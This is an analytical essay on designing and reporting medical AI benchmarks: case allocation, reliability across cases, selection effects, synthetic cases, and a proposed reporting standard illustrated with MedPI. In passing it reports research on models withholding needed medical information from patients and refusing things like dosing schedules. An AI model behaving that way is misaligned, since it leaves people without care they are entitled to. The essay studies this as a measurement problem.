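How often a kind of question is asked is also a poor guide to its risk. In the four-country study, an AI judge rated 33 to 48 percent of conversations about symptoms and conditions as high-risk, compared with 8 to 12 percent of those seeking general information. Allocating cases by frequency would therefore give the most cases to one of the safer kinds of question. One of the researchers checked 128 high-risk ratings and found a concrete fault behind each, but no clinicians scored the conversations, so the percentages are rough.

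A hospital's own records and patient messages are probably its best source of cases, although they miss people who never made contact. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) takes common question patterns from logs of Google's Gemini app, such as whether a drug is safe with a certain condition, and uses a model to fill in the details from individual patients' records. The model also removes questions that a real user would be unlikely to ask. This makes the set more realistic on average, but it could also remove the unusual questions that a safety test needs.

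Logs and local records are the right basis for the weights in an overall average. But deciding whether to include a cell, and how many cases it needs at minimum, requires clinical judgment of the kind examiners use when they write a blueprint.

### How many different cases?

Examiners have also studied how many cases a fair test needs. Their main difficulty is case specificity. *Script Concordance Tests*, a guide to one kind of medical examination, explains that a person's success on one clinical problem is a poor predictor of their success on another. According to *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the correlation between results on different cases rarely exceeds 0.1 to 0.3. Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians* found that qualified anesthesiologists' performance in simulated emergencies also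 depended heavily on the scenario.

If r is the correlation between two cases, the reliability of an average over k cases is

R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

A reliability of 1 would mean that a second set of cases ranked the candidates identically. Examiners usually want at least 0.8 when a career depends on the result. Reaching 0.8 takes 10 cases if r is 0.3 and 36 if r is 0.1. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* reports a reliability of 0.42 for a two-case examination in Australia and New Zealand, and calculates that exceeding 0.8 would take 11 cases. Differences between examiners accounted for only 3.5 percent of the variation in scores, so adding examiners would have helped much less than adding cases.

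*Acceptability of the 8-case objective structured clinical examination of medical students* found, by contrast, that cases accounted for at most 2 percent of the variation in a Korean examination, and that checklist items within cases mattered more. This is weaker evidence against case specificity than it looks, because the figure appears to measure how much the cases differed in overall difficulty, while case specificity means that different students do well on different cases.

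#### Does this apply to language models?

Nobody seems to have published the same correlation for language models on clinical cases, though several studies have measured something similar. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that 81.8 percent of the variation in physicians' grades remained after accounting for the physician and the grading criterion. The paper compares this with a study of 6,342 medical students in which about 80 percent of the error variance was at the level of individual items. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the HealthBench figure concerns the graders and the remaining variation also includes real differences in quality between the responses.

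*ReasonBENCH* (2025) measured the models themselves on general reasoning tasks. Repeating the same question explained about 1 percent or less of the variation, while the difficulty of the question and the match between question and system explained much more. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that 59 percent of the variation in safety scores came from different models doing well on different benchmarks. Because it tested only five models, its reliability estimate of 0.25 has an interval from 0 to 0.88, too wide to be much use.

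The best clinical evidence comes from Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026), a benchmark in which a model reads a summary of what a synthetic patient told a general practitioner and decides whether to flag a dangerous condition. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 73.5, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 matches flagging every patient with the same condition. The interval around that score is 69.5–77.3 when it accounts for chance variation in which patients represented each condition, and widens to 56.6–87.3 when it accounts for chance variation in which conditions were in the test. The same change reduces the number of model pairs with a clear difference from 140 to 86 out of 190.

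GPT-6.1 Sol missed 13 of the 640 serious cases (2.0 percent), and 11 of those 13 patients had pancreatic cancer. It missed only two of the other 615 serious cases. A benchmark without pancreatic cancer would have made the model look almost flawless, even with twice as many patients with the other conditions. Adding new clinical problems therefore seems to be a better use of the budget than adding more patients with the same one, at least until each important problem has enough cases for its own estimate.

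### Filling gaps and varying one factor

Few developers plan the full distribution of cases before they start building a benchmark. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) describes a way to improve a benchmark as it grows. It tests models on 195 emergency medicine tasks in which they search records, place orders and arrange transfers. For three of its six categories, the developer compared the existing tasks with a target distribution, wrote new tasks for the largest gap, and repeated the process. For example, if the target is 30 cases per cell and three cells have 28, 15 and 3, the next case goes to the cell with 3.

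This prevents developers from adding more of whatever is easiest to write, but it can only reveal gaps in the dimensions the target covers. Dent lists pediatric subspecialties and most obstetric emergencies as known gaps. In most tasks the right response was to do something, such as order a test or admit the patient, and too few tasks rewarded holding back, an imbalance unrelated to specialty.

Dent added ten tasks that call for restraint. GPT-5.4 passed 53 percent of its attempts at these, compared with 12.6 percent on the original 195. Adding the ten to the set would raise the model's average pass rate only to about 14.6 percent, but if half of the tasks called for restraint, the average would be about 33 percent. The ten tasks also exposed two dangerous errors that the original set had not. In four of six attempts, models started an insulin infusion for ketoacidosis caused by alcohol.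 In two of six, they gave a clot-dissolving drug to a patient whose speech problem came from low blood sugar.

A factorial design instead tests the effects of individual factors. It includes every combination of a few factors, so each case has a counterpart that differs in only one. The ChatGPT Health triage study used this design, with 16 versions of every vignette. Cortico Health Technologies tested a single factor by running 900 cases twice, the second time with an added line giving the clinician's harmless working diagnosis. Because nothing else differed, a change in results would have been good evidence that the line caused it. None of the seven models showed a statistically significant change after correction for multiple tests.

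Pairs that differ in more than one way are harder to interpret. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold information that a patient needs. In 22 pairs of scenarios, the same problem came once from a patient and once from a doctor, such as how to taper a tranquilizer after a psychiatrist retires. All five models in the main comparison left out more information when the patient asked. But the two versions also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, and 14 pairs had different reference answers. Gringras therefore attributes the gap to the whole framing and not to the person's identity alone.

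Factorial versions also add cases without adding clinical problems. A benchmark of 300 cases could cover 300 problems once each or about 19 problems in 16 versions each. Because of case specificity, performance on one problem poorly predicts performance on another, so a small set of problems gives a less reliable overall score. The second option therefore makes sense only when the effect of the factors is the main question.

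### When selection changes the meaning of an average

Developers usually write or collect more cases than they keep, and the rule for keeping them changes what the average score means. Gringras piloted scenarios and, apart from a few controls, kept only those that triggered a safety reflex, such as refusing to give a dosing schedule, in at least four models. He dropped otherwise suitable scenarios that triggered it in only one.

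In the finished benchmark, 31 percent of the main evaluator's scores were 2 or more on a scale of omission harm from 0 to 4. This figure measures how models respond when caution and good care conflict, but not how often they conflict. Gringras says the scenarios do not represent ordinary use. If one real request in 50 resembled them and models withheld nothing elsewhere, the rate over all requests would be 0.6 percent. The selection rule also favors models with unusual faults, because it excludes scenarios that only one model fails.

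Selecting cases that a model gets right has the opposite effect. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of how models gather clinical evidence, kept 181 of its initial 320 cases, mainly by requiring a correct diagnosis when the model had all the information. This is reasonable for separating poor questioning from poor diagnosis. But the study kept only 34 of the 100 cases from DiagnosisArena, compared with 98 of the 140 from AgentClinic, so DiagnosisArena's share of the set fell from 31 to 19 percent. An average over the 181 cases therefore covers only problems the model could solve with all the information, and the mix of sources depends partly on the model's ability.

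Filtering for quality can be just as selective. An early version of MedSafe-Dx gave all patients with the same condition the same severity label. Its developers audited 150 cases against a reference based on medical literature. Of the 142 cases that could be decided from the reference, the labels disagreed with it in 37. The developers replaced the labels with rules based on each patient's symptoms, and set cases aside when the summary could not support an answer. For example, bronchitis with serious breathlessness could need hospital care, but deciding requires an oxygen reading that the summary lacks.

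The rules set aside 24 percent of the adult patients in the source data. In the audit, models gave unsafe answers to 27.0 percent of the set-aside cases and 14.8 percent of the kept cases. If those rates held for the whole source, the unsafe share would be about 17.7 percent, about 3 points higher than for the kept cases alone. The exact difference is uncertain because the rates are based on judgments by two AI reviewers, and models from the ranking had helped to produce the reference.

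Cortico Health Technologies was right not to score cases against labels it couldn't defend. However, its filtering rules removed 80 percent of the bronchitis cases and 97 percent of those with localized swelling, but only about 1 percent of those with the most dangerous conditions. A developer who allocates cases carefully and then filters them can therefore end up with a very different matrix from the one they planned, and would need to write replacements for the cells that lost the most.

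### Filling cells with synthetic cases

The easiest way to fill a matrix is to have a language model write the cases. It could write a thousand in an afternoon, and every cell would have its 30. But the 30 cases in a cell might all be rewordings of one problem, which would make the coverage nominal.

*KinyaMed* (2026) is unusually open about the limits of its evaluation set, which crosses languages with levels of medical urgency. The set contains many rows built from only nine source sentences. The developer's software counts distinct sentences and withholds results for 38 of the cells. It requires 710 distinct sentences before it reports overall accuracy.

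Software that generates patients from statistics can also produce many similar cases. In the MedSafe-Dx source data, a program that used no medical knowledge could name the true condition in 97.5 percent of cases by finding the most similar patient. Patients in real clinics surely vary more.

Synthetic cases may also leave out the user history that makes advice dangerous. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their AI judge what users had revealed in earlier conversations, it changed about a quarter of its safe ratings to unsafe. Fitness advice went from one of the safest categories to one of the riskiest. Some of the increase in unsafe ratings may come from the judge rating more strictly whenever an illness is mentioned, but advice to fast really is more dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

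Synthetic cases are still more useful than an empty cell. The ten restraint tasks in HealthCraft were synthetic, and they revealed two potentially fatal errors. A failure on a medically sound synthetic case is good evidence of a fault in the model. Passing every case is much weaker evidence of safety, and its strength depends on how many distinct problems the cases contain. For medication advice in pregnancy, 30 cases about different drugs, illnesses and stages of pregnancy would support a useful bound on the model's failure rate, while 30 versions of a question about one blood pressure drug would test only its advice on that drug.

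## What should a benchmark report show so that its score is not misread?

The score from even a well-designed set of cases is misleading if readers don't know what the set leaves out. Several proposals and guidelines would make such omissions easier to see, but none covers everything a reader needs, so a full reporting standard has to combine them and add a few items.

### What current proposals and guidelines require

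Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a Query Profile, which describes its questions on five dimensions. Clinical topic coverage is the balance of medical subjects, and intent distribution is the mix of purposes, such as triage or education. Context richness is how often the questions include useful clinical details. Clinical complexity covers urgency and risk, and data integration covers laboratory results, vital signs and imaging. They have released an open-source toolkit that tags a dataset's questions and produces the profile without manual labeling.

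Rajkomar and colleagues model their proposal on CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomized trials. As they explain it, CONSORT requires researchers to report who took part, so that readers can judge whether the results apply to other patients. Researchers don't have to prove that the treatment works less well in people the trial excluded. By the same logic, a benchmark developer should disclose that a group is missing even if nobody has shown that models do worse with it. Rajkomar and colleagues hope that journals and funders will make profiles routine, as happened with CONSORT. The analogy is weaker here, because companies often release benchmarks without going through a journal.

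A Query Profile that listed each dimension separately would not show an empty cell, such as the one in MedPI for medication advice in pregnancy. However, the toolkit tags every question, so a developer could tabulate topic against intent and publish the grid, though the profile would still contain no scores.

Two guidelines for medical research partly cover the mix of cases. *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a 12-item checklist developed with 531 clinicians, researchers, editors and other stakeholders. Researchers who follow it publish their prompts and the sources of those prompts, explain how they chose the sample size, and report their evaluation of potentially harmful responses. CHART has no item on the mix of cases itself or on results for different groups of patients, so readers would have to sort the published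 prompts themselves to work out the mix.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. Its checklist requires authors to describe the distribution of their data, explain how they handled imbalance, and justify any exclusions. But the examples for the distribution item are source, language and country of origin, so a study could arguably satisfy it without counting cases by medical problem. Studies that use patient records must also report the patients' key characteristics, but no item requires results by subgroup.

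Authors don't always report everything a guideline lists. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist and found that dataset information was often incomplete. Some of those studies may predate the guideline, which came out in January 2025. Huo and colleagues cite evidence that reporting improved after earlier guidelines were published.

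The most useful checklist comes from outside medicine. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. The paper recommends that developers state which aspects of an ability the benchmark excludes, measure that ability's components separately, sample cases representatively, and report the sample size and the uncertainty of every main score. Developers would publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they skipped. Only 16 percent of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

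Better statistics alone would not keep a score from being misread. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still cover too little of what it is meant to measure. A narrow interval around MedPI's average would give no information about its 11 empty cells.

### A reporting standard

The standard below has nine items. Some come from the checklists above, and others address problems in MedPI and similar benchmarks. The last column compares the MedPI paper against each item.

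| What to report | Misreading it prevents | In the MedPI paper? |
|---|---|---|
| The full matrix, with case counts and empty cells marked | Assuming that every listed reason was tested with every listed objective | Yes |
| The reason each cell is empty | Mistaking an untested situation for an impossible one | No |
| Planned and completed runs for each cell and model | Assuming that every model took the same test | Totals for each model only |
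| Which scoring dimensions apply in which cells | Assuming that a safety score covers every patient | Yes, in an appendix |
| The weights behind every average | Assuming that all cases or topics count equally | Not fully |
| A score and an interval for each cell | Applying the average to every cell, or mistaking chance for a weakness | No, but the data are public |
| Results under other weights, and with one component left out | Treating a fragile lead as a general one | No |
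| The lowest score among adequately sampled cells | Assuming that a good average rules out a bad cell | No |
| A sentence naming what the benchmark did not test | Applying the score to patients unlike those tested | No |

The matrix should count distinct patients or problems and list repeated conversations separately. It also needs a row for cases the developers couldn't classify. *InclusionMed* identified a country for only 338 of the 1,034 tasks in its index, and 318 of those were associated with the United States. That is 94 percent of the classified tasks but 31 percent of all tasks, so either percentage alone could mislead.

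A benchmark's name is a poor substitute for these counts. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared the advertised subjects of English-language benchmarks with the subjects of their questions and found that 65 percent of the questions fell outside the advertised subjects.

A short label for each empty cell would be enough, such as "clinically impossible", "too difficult to grade", "removed by a filter" or "not yet written". A hospital that saw "not yet written" beside medication advice in pregnancy would know to run its own test.

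A report should state how it counts missing runs and why they are missing, because the counting rule can change the score. Suppose researchers plan 36 conversations in a cell and complete 27, and the model makes no serious error in 25 of those. Its success rate is 93 percent of the completed conversations, but 69 percent if the missing ones count as failures. MedPI averages over the existing conversations, while *InclusionMed* counts timeouts and runs that are still invalid after retries as failures. Counting a missing run as a failure can be reasonable if the model never answered, since the patient would have received no help. Excluding it can be reasonable if the researchers' own servers went down, since the model didn't cause the outage.

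The table of scoring dimensions would keep readers from assuming that MedPI's judges score every conversation on all 105 dimensions. They score each one on 46 general dimensions plus those for its objective, which comes to 62 for diagnosis, 59 for medication advice, 57 for treatment advice, 56 for lifestyle advice and 55 for screening.

*InclusionMed* is a good example of how to report weights. One small table lists the number of tasks, the runs per task, the scoring metric and the weight for each of its five benchmarks. Fajardo and colleagues explain that they normalize MedPI's marks and aggregate them within categories, but a reader would need more detail to reproduce the seven broad scores.

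Leaving out one component at a time shows how much a finding depends on each one. Without the anxiety patients, MedPI's evidence on differential diagnosis would come from only 12 patients, all with depression, and removing those as well would leave no evidence.

To report the lowest score among adequately sampled cells, developers have to set a minimum number of patients per cell, preferably before they see any results. In MedPI, a minimum of 12 patients would exclude only the breast cancer and pregnancy cells, while a minimum of 30 would exclude every cell. The report should list the excluded cells beside the lowest score. Otherwise, a developer could keep a dangerous situation out of the comparison by testing only a few patients in it.

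### A results statement for MedPI

A model results statement puts the most important of these items in one paragraph. For MedPI, it could read:

> MedPI tested nine language models as doctors in English text consultations with 366 simulated adults. The patients cover 34 of 45 combinations of encounter reason and objective, with 3 to 12 patients in each. Eight models completed 830 to 837 of up to 1,098 planned conversations, and MedGemma completed 421. GPT-5 averaged between 60 and 70 percent on Patient Safety & Care. The medication-safety part of that score comes from 90 patients, none of whom came about a pregnancy. Most models scored low on differential diagnosis, which MedPI tested only in 24 patients with anxiety or depression. All nine scored 20 percent or less on explaining the limitations of tests, based on 81 patients. AI judges gave all the scores, and their agreement with medical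 experts is unknown. MedPI did not test diagnosis in patients who came about a physical condition, medication or treatment advice for patients who came about a pregnancy, or care for anyone under 21.

The statement's main weakness is that it has no cell scores or intervals, because the paper doesn't report them.

The paper's abstract mostly describes how the benchmark works, including its five components, the scoring dimensions and the names of the nine models. It gives the numbers of patients and conversations, but no scores and no indication that any cells are empty. Two of its claims are stronger than those in the paper's main text. The abstract reports low performance "for all LLMs", particularly on differential diagnosis, whereas the discussion attributes significant deficiencies in that area to "most LLMs". The abstract describes the AI judges as "calibrated", but the limitations section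 states that their agreement with medical experts across the 105 dimensions is unknown.

The abstract ends by suggesting that the work can help guide the use of language models for diagnosis and treatment recommendations. This fairly describes what such a benchmark could do, but a reader could easily assume it includes diagnosing asthma or treating a pregnant woman. An abstract for a new benchmark has to explain the method, which leaves little room for caveats, but a sentence about the main gaps would be about as long as the list of model names.

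### Objections to fuller reporting

Including all nine items need not make a report too long. The main text needs only the matrix and the results statement, and the rest can go in an appendix or a data file. The extra work is also modest. For example, a short script could use MedPI's released files to compute the cell scores and the results under other weights without rerunning any model.

Readers over-interpret scores for small cells. Researchers have inferred weaknesses in whole medical specialties from 12 or 15 exam questions. But three patients may be the only evidence about a dangerous situation, and hiding their results would hide any failures. A sensible compromise is to print raw results for small cells, such as "two of three patients", and reserve percentages and intervals for cells above a minimum size. Nobody should rank models on cells below that size.

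*EvalSafetyGap* cites a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that lists gaming among nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking. Publishing a list of empty cells could make a benchmark slightly easier to game, but model developers would have little to exploit because those cells contain no test cases to memorize. If the list encouraged them to improve medication advice in pregnancy, patients would benefit. The filled cells are a greater risk, since a model may have seen their cases in training. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some cases private for this reason, and a benchmark's developer can publish the number of cases in each cell without revealing the cases themselves.

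Benchmark makers have an incentive to label an awkward cell "clinically impossible" or merge it with an easier one. Publishing the task matrix and the reasons for its gaps before testing begins would make this harder to do unnoticed.

Benchmarks use different categories, and even one set of categories can produce different matrices if different models tag the queries. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 tagged the same HealthBench queries for Rajkomar and colleagues, they agreed on 92.6 percent of context tags, 83.7 percent of topic tags and 78.5 percent of intent tags. Two models put a query in the same cell of a topic-by-intent matrix only if they agree on both tags. If the disagreements were independent, that would happen for about two thirds of the queries.

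The supplement also lists five fields, including specialty, in which the two models' overall distributions differed significantly, although the main text states that there were none. Content filters also kept Claude from tagging 33 queries, including some about dangerous pathogens, so an automatic profile could omit sensitive cases that matter for safety. These problems are a reason to publish the label for every case, so that other researchers can correct the labels or sort the cases differently. Sorting is still worthwhile, because leaving the cases unsorted would hide the gaps completely.

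### What a leaderboard can show in one line

Many readers still want a single score, which is useful for some purposes. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* strongly criticizes aggregate scores but describes them as vital for tracking progress at a high level. A leaderboard can keep the aggregate score if it reports a few other numbers beside it.

The example below uses the invented model that scores 40 in MedPI's two diagnosis cells and 80 in the other filled cells. The intervals use an assumed standard deviation of 20 points among scores for patients in the same cell.

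| Model | Average score (95% interval) | Cells tested | Lowest cells with at least 12 patients | Benchmark version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 77 (75–79) | 34 of 45 | Diagnosis for anxiety and for depression, 40 each (27–53) | 1.0 |

The line is short enough for a ranking of twenty models, and it shows a buyer that the model is weak in diagnosis and that the benchmark has gaps. It could link to the full matrix. *InclusionMed* also shows its gaps simply. Its results table has columns for patients and the public and for medical knowledge that contain a dash for every model, so readers can see what is missing while they compare scores.

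### Comparing versions when the matrix has changed

A benchmark that fills its empty cells becomes more informative, but its new scores are no longer directly comparable with the old ones. Suppose an older model averages 78 over MedPI's 34 filled cells. A new version fills the other 11, and a newer model averages 80 on the original cells and 60 on the added ones. With all 45 cells weighted equally, the newer model's headline score is

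(34 × 80 + 11 × 60) ÷ 45 = 75.1.

A reader who saw only the two headline scores would think that the newer model was worse, although it did better on the cells that both models took. The change can be separated into two parts:

S₂ − S₁ = (a₂ − a₁) + v(b₂ − a₂).

S₁ and S₂ are the old and new headline scores, and a₁ and a₂ are the two models' averages on the shared cells. b₂ is the newer model's average on the added cells, and v is those cells' share of the total weight. In the example, better performance on the shared cells adds 2 points and the harder new cells subtract 4.9, so the headline score falls by 2.9. The formula holds only if the shared cells keep the same weights relative to one another.

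*InclusionMed* plans a similar separation for its future releases. It would compare models on the benchmarks that two releases share, using the same tasks, scoring and conditions, and report the coverage gained from new tasks separately. Bean and colleagues also recommend reporting results on both the revised benchmark and the original. The best comparison would also run the older model on the new cells. If that model is no longer available, its score for those cells should stay blank.

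If the cases or judges have changed between two versions of a benchmark, a comparison should use only cases that appear in both, even when the versions share the same cells. The new judges should also mark the old conversations again, which MedPI's released transcripts would make possible. If developers relabel the axes, for example by replacing "lupus" with "joint pain", they should keep the old labels on the old cases so that anyone can reconstruct both matrices.

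Versions of a benchmark in different languages need the same care. According to *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, 76 percent of the questions in KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to the MMLU exam benchmark, concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics. More than half of the questions in the English MMLU concern the humanities and social sciences. A lower score on the Korean test may therefore reflect weakness in technical subjects rather than in Korean.

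Outsiders often can't make these comparisons. *InclusionMed* found that only 104 of its 388 candidate benchmarks provided enough material for direct reproduction. For the rest, readers have to rely on the developers to rerun older models and publish the results on the shared cases.
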